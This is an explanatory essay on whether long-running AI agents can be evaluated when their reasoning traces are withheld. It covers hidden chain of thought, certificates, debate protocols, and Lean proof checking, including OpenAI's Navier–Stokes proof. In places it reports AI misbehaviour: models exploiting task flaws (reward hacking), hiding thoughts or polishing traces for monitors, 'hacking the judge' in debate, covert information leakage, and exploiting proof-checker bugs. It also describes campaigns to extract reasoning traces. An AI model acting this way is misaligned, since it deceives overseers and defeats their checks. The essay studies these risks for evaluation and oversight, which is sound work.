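# Can AI systems that work for hours or days be evaluated reliably when their reasoning is not published?

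## What is kept back, and what would a reliable evaluation have to show?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a code editor or a web browser, to work over many steps towards a goal a person has set. As of 2026, some agents work on a single research problem for hours or days, and the companies that build them announce the results, such as a proof, a program or a paper. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made one such announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

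Evaluating an AI system means finding out what it can do and how it behaves. Evaluators often test a chatbot by scoring it on questions with known answers. A task that takes an agent two days is harder to grade. The right answer may not be known in advance, and the agent issues perhaps thousands of commands and generates a lot of working text, most of which the developer does not publish.

### The parts of a run

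In an invented example, a weather service has a program that takes an hour to turn each day's satellite readings into a forecast map. An engineer gives an agent a copy of the program, a set of tests and two days, and asks for a faster version that draws the same maps.

A *run* is one attempt at one task from start to finish, by one agent or a group of agents working together. The two days are one run. If the engineer wipes everything and starts the agent again on the original program, that is another run, even if it produces no result.

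Before it acts, the model generates text in which it works out what to do. It might write that most of the hour goes on reading files, that reading several at once might help, or that the last change broke a test. This text is the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. When the agent acts, the software around the model records its commands, edits, tool calls and messages, with their results, in the *action log*. The log might show that the agent deleted a test and restored it twenty minutes later, but one would have to look in the trace for a reason. The log is valuable in large part because it doesn't depend on the model's own account of what it did.

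Developers often offer a *summary* of the reasoning in place of the trace. The *output* is what the run delivers, which in this example is a program that draws the map in twelve minutes, plus a one-page note on what changed.

An outsider may get any of this, or very little of it.

| What the outsider gets | What the outsider can do in the weather example |
|---|---|
| The output only | Time the new program and compare its maps with the old ones |
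| The output and a summary of the reasoning | Also learn, in someone else's words, which ideas led to the gain |
| The action log | Count the versions the agent tried, find the deleted test, spot any code it downloaded |
| The full reasoning trace | Read what the model wrote before it deleted the test, and which ideas it dropped untried |
| Access to the model itself | Start fresh runs, on this program and on others, and count the successes |

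The kinds of access listed in the rows can occur separately. A paying customer can run a commercial model a hundred times without seeing any of its raw reasoning, and a developer could publish the whole trace of one run by a model that nobody outside the company can use. A customer who builds an agent on a commercial model also usually has the action log, because the customer's own software carries out the tool calls. Readers of an announcement have only what the developer attached to it.

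### What developers show in 2026

OpenAI withholds the raw text of its models' reasoning but discloses its length. According to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for programmers from the period of its GPT-5.5 model, customers pay for the reasoning and can request a summary of it. They also get a count of the reasoning tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens the model produced are reasoning, so the customer sees about a seventh of the output.

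Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is at least as strict. *Thinking*, its corresponding guide for Claude, says, "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought". A different model writes the summary, and on most of the newer Claude models even the summary is off unless the customer turns it on. The customer does receive the complete reasoning, but it is encrypted and only the server can decrypt it. While the agent is using tools, the customer's software has to send this encrypted reasoning back unchanged so that the model can continue where it left off. Some Claude models also write short progress notes between tool calls for the person watching, and the customer gets these in summarised form too. If a customer asks a recent Claude model to write out its internal reasoning in its answer, the request may fail with a refusal categorised as "reasoning_extraction".

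Programmers using Google's Gemini models can turn on "thought summaries", which Google describes as summarised versions of the model's raw thoughts.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that training produces, then run the model on their own machines and keep every word it generates. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, also returns the trace to customers of its hosted service, in a separate field next to the answer. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* shows a short run in full. A user asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model writes that it needs the date first, calls a date tool, receives 19 April 2026, writes that tomorrow must be the 20th, calls a weather tool and answers. Without the reasoning, a reader would still have the two tool calls, their results and the answer, but would have to guess at the links between them, which is easy with two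 calls and much harder with two thousand.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models output their raw chain of thought in a separate channel, while its hosted models "will not offer this feature for the time being", according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. Access to the raw reasoning therefore depends less on which company made the model than on whether that company hosts the model or releases its weights.

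Anthropic's practice has also changed. When it introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it showed the model's thought process in raw form. In *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic argued that this made answers easier for users to check, and that its researchers had used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers to find signs of deception. It called the feature a research preview and promised to reconsider the decision for later models, which led to the present rule.

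### Why they withhold it

One reason developers withhold reasoning traces is to make their models harder to copy. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor can also do it through ordinary paid access. A trace is especially useful to a competitor because it contains the intermediate steps as well as the answer. When OpenAI first hid a model's reasoning, it listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).

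In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw over 16 million exchanges from Claude. Anthropic says that some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. The attribution rests mostly on Anthropic's own account data. In *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini output its full reasoning.

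Neither of those reports explicitly gives copying as the reason for showing summaries. Anthropic's guide gives only a vague reason, "preventing misuse". In 2025, Anthropic meant jailbreaking, because someone who can read a model's reasoning may find better ways to get around its safeguards. The term very probably covers copying now too, but this is an inference.

The other main reason is safety. OpenAI argued in 2024 that a hidden trace could help the developer watch for bad behaviour, such as signs that a model is manipulating its user. This works only if training does not restrict what the model writes there. A model trained to keep its trace polite and in line with company policy may learn to produce a presentable trace whatever it goes on to do, and the trace then loses its value as a warning. But an untrained trace may contain things that no company wants to show customers, so the developer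 hides it. OpenAI acknowledged that this decision has disadvantages, and said it tries to make up for them in part by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. Anthropic raised a related worry in 2025, which it called much more speculative, that models might start to hide some of their thoughts if they learn in training that those thoughts will be displayed.

Developers also have smaller reasons for withholding raw traces. The traces can contain dangerous material, and in 2025, when Anthropic showed the rest of the reasoning, it still encrypted such passages. Traces also contain false starts that some users find frustrating. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives only the reason "for safety".

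These reasons for withholding traces from the general public seem fairly strong, to the extent that distillation works. They are weaker when applied to an outside evaluator who reads the traces under a confidentiality agreement, because the evaluator will not train a rival model on them and the developer has little reason to polish them.

### Five claims in one announcement

Suppose the weather service's supplier announces, "Our agent made a forecasting program five times faster in two days." A reader could take at least five different claims from that sentence, and evidence for one may not support another at all.

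1. The output is correct. The new program really takes twelve minutes and its maps match the old ones. Anyone with both programs and enough test data can look into this, and the history of the run hardly matters.

2. The system can do it again at a known rate. For this one needs the *attempt count*, the number of problems and runs tried, failures included. One success in one run and one success in eighty look identical in an announcement that mentions only the success. How much attempts matter is plain from a test in OpenAI's 2024 post, in which a version of its o1 model, with extra training in programming, sat the problems of an international programming olympiad. With 50 submissions per problem it scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

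3. The system did the work itself. Perhaps the engineer looked in on the first evening and mentioned that the file reading was slow. Or the agent found a finished fast version on the internet and copied it in. The twelve minutes are equally real in both cases, but they say much less about the agent.

4. The result is new. Other weather services may have used the same trick for years. Settling this takes a search of earlier work by someone who knows the field, and the run itself is only part of the evidence.

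5. The system behaved acceptably on the way. An agent could deliver a correct and fast program after using a colleague's password to get time on a bigger computer. No amount of testing the program would bring that to light.

Whether a system can be evaluated therefore depends on which claim is being tested. An outsider who has only the output is well placed to test the first claim but not the last.

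A reliable evaluation has to measure what it claims to measure, and it has to produce a similar result when someone repeats it. Timing the weather program ten times on the same machine will give twelve minutes nearly every time. This measures that program's speed well, but it doesn't show whether the agent is good at speeding up programs in general. An evaluator could get much closer to that claim by giving the agent three unfamiliar programs, one run each, but with so few runs the agent might succeed twice this week and not at all the next.

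### Where people disagree

On one view, a result should be judged on its own evidence, and the reasoning behind it can stay private. The usual model is mathematics, where a referee checks the proof on the page without asking for the author's discarded drafts. A proof found by luck after forty failures is as valid as one found by insight. People who hold this view can add that a reasoning trace may distract from the real test, since it may not show why the model did what it did. On this view, if the maps match and the run takes twelve minutes, an account of how the agent got there makes no difference to the result, whether or not it is persuasive.

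The opposing view is that people nearly always take an announcement of this kind as a claim about the system, and that such a claim needs evidence about the system's process. They want to know whether to give the agent the next job, perhaps one where nobody can check the answer. OpenAI has made much of this case itself. Its paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that when a system's decisions are hard to supervise directly, it is important to understand how the system reached them, and that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In another post, OpenAI reported that its more capable models had become increasingly good at exploiting flaws in their tasks. It also called it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review by hand 10,000 or more lines of complex code written by a superior programmer. OpenAI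 can read its own models' reasoning traces, but its customers don't have that access.

The two camps are partly addressing different questions, one about whether the output is correct and the other about rates, authorship and conduct. But they do disagree about how to evaluate those 10,000 lines. The first camp would have the evaluator test the code harder, since in principle it can be checked directly. The second would reply that no one will test all of it, and that an evaluator who must decide where to look needs to know what the agent was trying to do.

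## When can a result be checked without knowing how it was found?

How much an evaluator can learn by testing an output directly depends on the kind of output. A stranger can check some outputs completely in a few minutes without knowing where they came from.

In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured that, for every n above 2, it takes at least n nth powers to add up to another nth power. If he was right, five fifth powers might add up to a fifth power, but four never could. Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on Sums of Like Powers*, refuted this with one equation:

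27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

In 1966, L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin reported that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, a counterexample to a conjecture of Euler's. They wrote only that they had found it by a direct search on a CDC 6600, the most powerful computer of its time. They published no program or record of the search, but a reader can check the result without either. The four powers on the left are 14,348,907; 4,182,119,424; 16,105,100,000; and 41,615,795,893. They add up to 61,917,364,224, which is 144⁵. The check takes twenty multiplications and three additions, whereas there are about 18 million ways to pick four positive whole numbers below 144, allowing repeats.

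The check can also reveal copying errors. Hayes (2014), in *Four Fifths = A Fifth*, describes finding the equation in a 1970 paper with 85 misprinted for 84. When he typed in the numbers, the two sides didn't match. He later noticed that he could have spotted the error without a computer. The misprinted left side adds three odd numbers and an even one, so its total is odd, but 144⁵ is even.

But Lander and Parkin also wrote that this was the *smallest* case of four fifth powers summing to a fifth power, and the addition above doesn't show that. To confirm it, someone has to repeat the whole search through the smaller combinations with a program they trust, although this is now quick (Hayes rediscovered the equation on a laptop in about 30 seconds). If a bug made the 1966 program skip some numbers, the equation would still be correct, but a smaller one might exist.

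### Certificates

The four numbers on the left are a *certificate*, an output that a short mechanical check can confirm or reject. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions that have such a certificate whenever the answer is yes. The certificate's length and the time needed to check it must grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One such question is whether a school can fit its classes into thirty periods a week without a clash, and a timetable without clashes is the certificate.

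The definition of NP requires a short certificate only when the answer is "yes". If no timetable works, the school has nothing comparable to hand over, and nobody knows a general way to write a short certificate for a "no". Nobody has proved that finding certificates is harder than checking them, either. This is the P versus NP problem, where P is the class of questions that a computer can answer without being given a certificate, in a time that grows as a fixed power of their length. Most researchers expect that finding certificates is harder. An evaluator can benefit without a proof whenever checking is much faster in practice, as when an agent spends two days searching for a result that takes a minute to check.

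### What checks each kind of output

Few of the things that agents deliver are certificates in the strict sense.

| Output | What checks it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Construction or counterexample | A calculation on the object itself | Any added claim that it is the smallest or the best |
| Program with a complete specification | A proof that it meets the specification, or a check on each result | Behaviour on inputs that nobody tried, if there were only tests |
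| Formal proof | A proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every step by computer | The match between the formal statement and the claim in the announcement |
| Ordinary written proof | Expert readers, step by step | Errors that the readers miss |
| Experimental finding | Repeating the experiment | The choice of which runs to report |
| Claim that nothing better exists | A proof, or a search through every alternative | A gap in the search |

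A complete specification states what a program must do for every possible input. The weather service from the previous section nearly has one, since the old program determines what each map should look like. The engineer can compare the maps for the days in her archive, but she would need a proof to know that they will match on every future day. An agent that knows which days are in the archive could write a program that matches the old one on those days but not on others.

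A written proof takes longer to check than a certificate, and the check is not mechanical, but the whole argument is on the page. An experimental paper, however, only reports the evidence. Suppose an agent tries forty changes to a training method, none of which has any effect, and tests each at the usual 5% significance level. The chance that at least one looks like an improvement is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If the agent then writes up only that one, every number in the paper may be accurate and the conclusion false. Readers therefore need the number of attempts to judge whether an experimental result is right, as well as how often the system succeeds. An outsider who has only the paper would have to run the experiment again to check the result.

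### Why spot checks fail for a chain of reasoning

When a full check takes too long, the obvious thing is to check a sample. Suppose an argument has n steps and m of them are wrong. A step picked at random is sound with probability 1 − m/n, so all of k picks are sound with probability of about (1 − m/n)ᵏ, and the chance of catching at least one error is about

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

A reviewer who checks 50 of 1,000 steps at random has about a 92% chance of catching at least one error if 50 steps are wrong, but only a 5% chance if one step is wrong. To raise that 5% to 95%, she would have to check 950 steps.

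Whether checking a random sample is enough depends on how much the parts of the result rely on each other. In a dataset of 1,000 independent labels, one wrong label does little harm, and a sample is fairly good at detecting when many are wrong. If a reviewer checks 50 labels and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the labels are wrong, which may be all she wants to know. In a proof, each step usually depends on earlier ones, so a single bad step can invalidate the conclusion, and a sample is nearly useless for finding just one.

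Long chains also need very reliable steps. If each of 1,000 steps independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%. At 99.99% per step, it is about 90%. The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic for real proofs, since mathematicians can often repair a bad step and the theorem may be true anyway. Mistakes in real work also tend to cluster, and experienced readers don't choose which steps to check at random. Still, a reader who finds no mistakes in 50 steps has learned very little about the other 950.

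### Proofs that a verifier can question or sample

Computer scientists have designed checks in which a single error affects many of the possible random tests, so a few tests will probably find it. One example is Freivalds' check, which tests whether two matrices (grids of numbers) were multiplied correctly. Suppose the matrices are 1,000 by 1,000 and one of the million entries in the claimed product is wrong. Checking one random entry would find the error one time in a million. Freivalds' check instead multiplies the claimed product by a random column of zeros and ones, which adds up a random selection of about half the entries in each row. It compares these sums with the correct ones, which it gets by multiplying the second original matrix by the same column and then multiplying the first matrix by the result. The sums differ whenever the wrong entry is selected, which happens half the time.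 Twenty repeats miss the error less than once in a million and take around 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to work out the product again by the schoolbook method.

An *interactive proof* extends this idea to a conversation. A powerful *prover* makes a claim, and a much weaker *verifier* asks it questions that depend on random choices. In the best-known construction, the verifier turns the claim into one about a polynomial and asks for its value at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a prover that gives one false answer almost certainly has to give another to stay consistent, until the claim is simple enough for the verifier to check alone. Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that every problem in PSPACE, the class a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, has an interactive proof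 with a fast verifier.

The theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, a verifier that never makes mistakes, random choices that the prover can't predict, and a claim in exact mathematical form. An ordinary research paper doesn't meet most of these conditions. It can't answer a verifier's questions, though the model that wrote it might be able to. Exactness is harder to achieve. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem becomes false once the computation can consult a black box, meaning something that gives answers by a process nobody has written down. A human expert's judgement that "this step follows" is a black box, and so is a laboratory measurement. The method has to turn every step into algebra, which it can't do with either of these.

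Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, try to adapt the idea to a person who questions a language model without seeing its internals. The person accepts a claim after enough checks have passed and rejects it at the first failure. Zhang and colleagues prove that, whatever the model answers, the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a level chosen in advance, as long as someone can quantify how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in checking.

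For a conference schedule with J requirements, checking one requirement at random exposes a schedule with a conflict with probability at least 1/J. With 1,000 requirements, the guaranteed chance is only 1 in 1,000, the same as for the spot check. For a step in a research proof, there is no obvious way to work out the probability that a check exposes an error. More checks also give the reviewer more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. If she carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and every slip makes her reject, a true claim passes fifty checks only about 36% of the time. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations on two sets of hard exam questions, with a second model as the reviewer. The answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others.

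In a *probabilistically checkable proof*, the prover rewrites the whole proof in a longer, redundant form, so that an error anywhere in the original shows up almost everywhere in the new version. By the PCP theorem, proofs for every problem in NP can be rewritten this way, and a verifier can then test one by reading just three randomly chosen bits, without exchanging messages with the prover. One test can miss a false proof, but its chance of catching one doesn't shrink as the proof gets longer, and repeating the test lowers the risk of missing it. In terms of the formula above, the rewriting turns one wrong step in 1,000 into something more like several hundred.

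This theorem, too, applies only to claims with an exact procedure for checking their proofs, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it also fails when the procedure queries a black box. The prover must fix the rewritten proof before it learns which bits the verifier will read. In mathematics, the rewriting also has to start from a fully formal proof. Anyone who has one can usually have a proof assistant check every step, so the sampling saves little work. Most of the effort goes into turning the paper into a formal proof, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

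### Debate before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to check claims that involve human judgement. Two AI systems take turns arguing for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides who won. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper calls an empirical question.

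Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes to show how a weak judge could check a count it could not make itself. One debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below a trillion and how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts must be false too, and the other debater, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half, and after about forty rounds they are down to one number, which the judge tests for being prime. The judge has only had to do some addition and that one test. Irving and colleagues relate debate to NP, where a single move gives the judge a certificate to check. A two-move debate determines whether some statement survives every possible objection, and each further move adds another layer of reply. With perfect play and enough moves, a fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE.

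A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), analyses the *cross-examination* version, in which Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the step's two inputs, which come to about 33 bits for a computation with a billion steps. Because Bob chooses the step, the judge makes one check instead of the 950 in the random sample.

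This works only if Bob can find the error. Both theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and when people tried debate without it, finding the error turned out to be the weak point. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests with human debaters and judges on physics questions, which ran into a problem it calls *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that has a fatal flaw somewhere, without either side knowing where.

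The clearest example is a large number x that is the product of two secret primes. Bob can quickly show that x isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly. Alice claims that x is prime, divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals, and says of each that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he would have to factor x to find out which. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge. In the physics debates, though, they couldn't find a feature that separated the obfuscated arguments from honest ones, which were also long and depended on many steps. They concluded, roughly in line with the spot-check formula, that one can trust only arguments in which random checking would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make it fail.

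One reply is to make the debaters write out the complete argument in a form that a human could check. In the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which requires this, the honest side can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing, and the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is quite short.

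*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a newer reply, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then earns a reward by picking a part where his estimate is wrong and saying whether it is too high or too low. If she has hidden one false part among ten and can't locate it herself, Bob gives each part a one-in-ten chance of being false. Whichever part she picks is probably true, in which case he is off by only a tenth and her reward is small. The paper proves that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her gains from lying, and that he doesn't need much more computing power than she does if the number of parts stays small. It doesn't give a practical way to build such a Bob, leaving that to training.

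The drawback is that honest arguments must be *stable*. This means that if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion fails with probability at most ρ times ε, for some small number ρ. A claim that most studies of a drug support it can be stable. If two thirds do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4. When an argument has q parts that must all hold, ρ equals q, and the protocol loses its advantage over picking parts at random. Mathematical proofs tend to have this structure, and the paper suggests machine-checked proofs for them. The protocol will reject some correct arguments, as the paper acknowledges, so Barnes and Christiano's problem remains for honest arguments that are long and fragile. (Three of the six authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.) The guarantee is also an average over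 many questions, meant for training a system to answer honestly, so it would not certify one particular paper.

Experiments with actual models have had mixed results so far. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate training reduced reward hacking when an AI judge supplied the training signal, but it describes "hacking the judge" as the default outcome unless the trainers restrict the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier work that compared four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best at a given gap in strength, but success fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used questions that were hard because of their specialist content rather than long reasoning, so its result for humans may not carry over to a two-day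 run.

Even a correct verdict covers only the question the judge was asked. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows in a formal model that a debater can shift its estimates slightly in every round, still win honestly, and convey a growing amount of information about something the judge never asked about.

Debate also can't make up for missing evidence. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss: if nobody uncovers the coin, two debaters can't usefully argue about whether it came up heads. Two systems arguing over whether an agent wrote the fast weather program itself or copied it from the internet would have much the same problem if the developer didn't release the action log.

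## Does a machine-checked proof remove the need to see the reasoning?

A computer checks every step of a formal proof, so even an enormously long one can serve as a certificate. In September 2026, OpenAI released a formal proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, on which thousands of its agents had worked for days. Few mathematicians doubt the theorem, but mathematicians are much less happy with the accompanying paper, which differs from the formal proof in places.

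### How Lean checks a proof

One can prove on paper, for example, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square can't be negative, and neither can x + 1 when x ≥ −1, so the product can't be either.

To prove this in Lean, a user first writes the claim as a formal statement, with x as a real number and x ≥ −1 as a hypothesis. Programmers know types as labels such as "whole number" or "text", which stop a program from dividing a name by three. Lean's types can also express whole theorems, and a proof of a theorem is an expression whose type is that theorem. A proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To use a lemma, the user must give it proofs of its hypotheses. If one is missing or proves the wrong thing, the types don't match and Lean rejects the expression.

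People and AI systems rarely write these expressions by hand. They mostly use *tactics*, small programs that search for the missing pieces. A tactic can be complicated and full of bugs without doing much harm, because a much smaller program, the *kernel*, does the final check on the expression it produces. Other programmers have written their own kernels. A Lean (2026) presentation lists three besides the reference kernel. According to the presentation, a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

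### What the check leaves to trust

In Lean, an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing argument in a proof. An author can also add axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. According to the *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual, Lean comes with three axioms that are known to be consistent, and it automatically tracks which axioms each proof depends on. One command lists them, including any leftover "sorry". Missing arguments and added axioms are therefore the easiest things for an outsider to check for. Rute (2025), writing in a discussion among Lean users, could imagine a proof that takes one important earlier result as an axiom because that result is too hard to verify in Lean. But he thought every extra axiom made a proof "twice as hard to trust".

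Checking that the formal statement matches the announced result is harder. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that amounts to this. A textbook defines n as the smallest whole number, counting 0, that is not the sum of two whole numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, because every whole number is itself plus 0, so n and r are undefined. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation that uses it gets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

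Contradictory hypotheses cause a similar problem. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a theorem with two incompatible assumptions in its preamble is easy to prove but establishes nothing. Rute mentioned this as one of the simple ways an AI system could make a proof look believable when it isn't.

Mistakes of this kind can occur on a large scale. Bastounis and colleagues describe a project in which Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Meta reported in its paper that the system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. A Lean user who went through that book could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Another user looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the system had proved only results already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but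 mostly by asking other AI systems.

The checking program can also be wrong. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The conjecture, which is still unsettled, says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof, which he produced with AI assistance, exploited a fault in how the kernel handled one kind of definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of "False", from which any theorem follows. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report, according to an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

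Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that the false proof also got past an independent kernel called nanoda. Nanoda didn't have the same fault, but according to the Lean (2026) release notes, a proof could exploit Lean's fault and an unrelated one in nanoda at the same time, and Kumar had demonstrated this. A second kernel protects well against accidents, but somewhat less well against an author who knows which two kernels the reader will use.

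People found other faults that summer, often with the help of AI models. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one in the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, showed a nonsensical proof that Lean had marked as correct. The proof exploited a fault outside the kernel, in a function that extracts parts of strings, and it worked in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

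Lean's manual recommends a tool called *comparator* as the "gold standard" for guarding against a dishonest proof. The reader supplies a file stating the theorem to be proved. Comparator builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, so that any code hidden in it can't interfere, and then checks that the result proves exactly that theorem using only permitted axioms. It can also run nanoda. The fault that Hulin found couldn't get past comparator, but the one Kumar found could. Comparator only compares one formal statement with another, so a person still has to check that the reader's file states the intended theorem.

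These bugs give little reason to doubt any particular theorem. The false proofs above were all deliberate, and an honest proof is very unlikely to hit such a bug by chance. The worry is greater for an agent rewarded in training for getting Lean to accept its proofs, since it might find a bug and exploit it. In late 2025, Rute thought such tricks had been rare so far. The LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* says that anyone who reviewed Kumar's proof, including Claude, could see that it cheated. It also records a wager on whether a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers within a year.

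### What OpenAI proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force. Another equation expresses the condition that the fluid can't be compressed. The open question was whether a motion that starts smoothly can develop a *singularity*, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for an answer.

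The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem has four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution. Under A and B, smooth fluid motion with no outside force stays smooth forever, in unlimited space (A) and in periodically repeating space (B). Under C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, smooth motion can break down in each of these spaces. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D, in which a fluid at rest begins to move under a smooth force and develops a singularity while its total energy stays finite. The company said it did not intend to claim the prize.

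It is easy to find solutions of the equation if one can choose the force f freely, because any incompressible motion u becomes a solution when f is defined as whatever is left over after putting u into the equation. But if the speed in u grows without limit, this force normally does too, and then it isn't smooth. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out, getting faster as it shrinks. The individual terms of the equation become huge near the singularity, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth. The result leaves A and B open, since a fluid with no force acting on it might still stay smooth forever.

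OpenAI's public code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes the two formal theorems. For every positive viscosity, there are smooth initial data and a smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts for all time. In unlimited space, the theorem rules out only solutions whose kinetic energy stays bounded.

A careful reader of the Lean code would check the definitions behind those words. If the definition of a force allowed forces that aren't smooth, the theorem would be far too easy to prove. A definition of "solution" that is too strict would also be a problem, because the theorem says that something does not exist. If a mistake made the conditions impossible to meet, no force would have a solution, and the theorem would be trivially true. This part of the check requires a mathematician who knows the field, but it covers only the final statement and its definitions, a small part of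 the code.

The repository comes with instructions for running comparator. It uses version 4.34.0-rc2 of Lean, which is later than the fixes for both the Collatz and Fermat faults.

### How the agents worked

OpenAI began the effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the unpublished work behind those rumours. OpenAI used an unreleased model that it describes as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its most advanced public model at the time. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could message each other, and gave different groups different versions of each problem.

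Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. In this case, the singularity forms without any outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result, and its staff continued to steer them.

The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. They reached it on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then, work on the problem had used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or around 13 million tokens per agent. Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and verifying it.

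From all this, OpenAI published a 166-page paper and the Lean code. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said that the code had compiled as expected and that the community seemed to agree that the result was correct. Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians were still trying to understand the paper, and they were confident in the result mainly because of Lean.

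### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

Bastounis and colleagues argue that people infer too much from the Lean check. They distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalisation, which means having an AI system translate mathematics into a formal language. In the first, the theorem is already stated in Lean, and the system uses a written proof as a guide to produce any proof that Lean accepts. In the second, the system must translate the whole text faithfully, including every lemma and argument. Success at the first task doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

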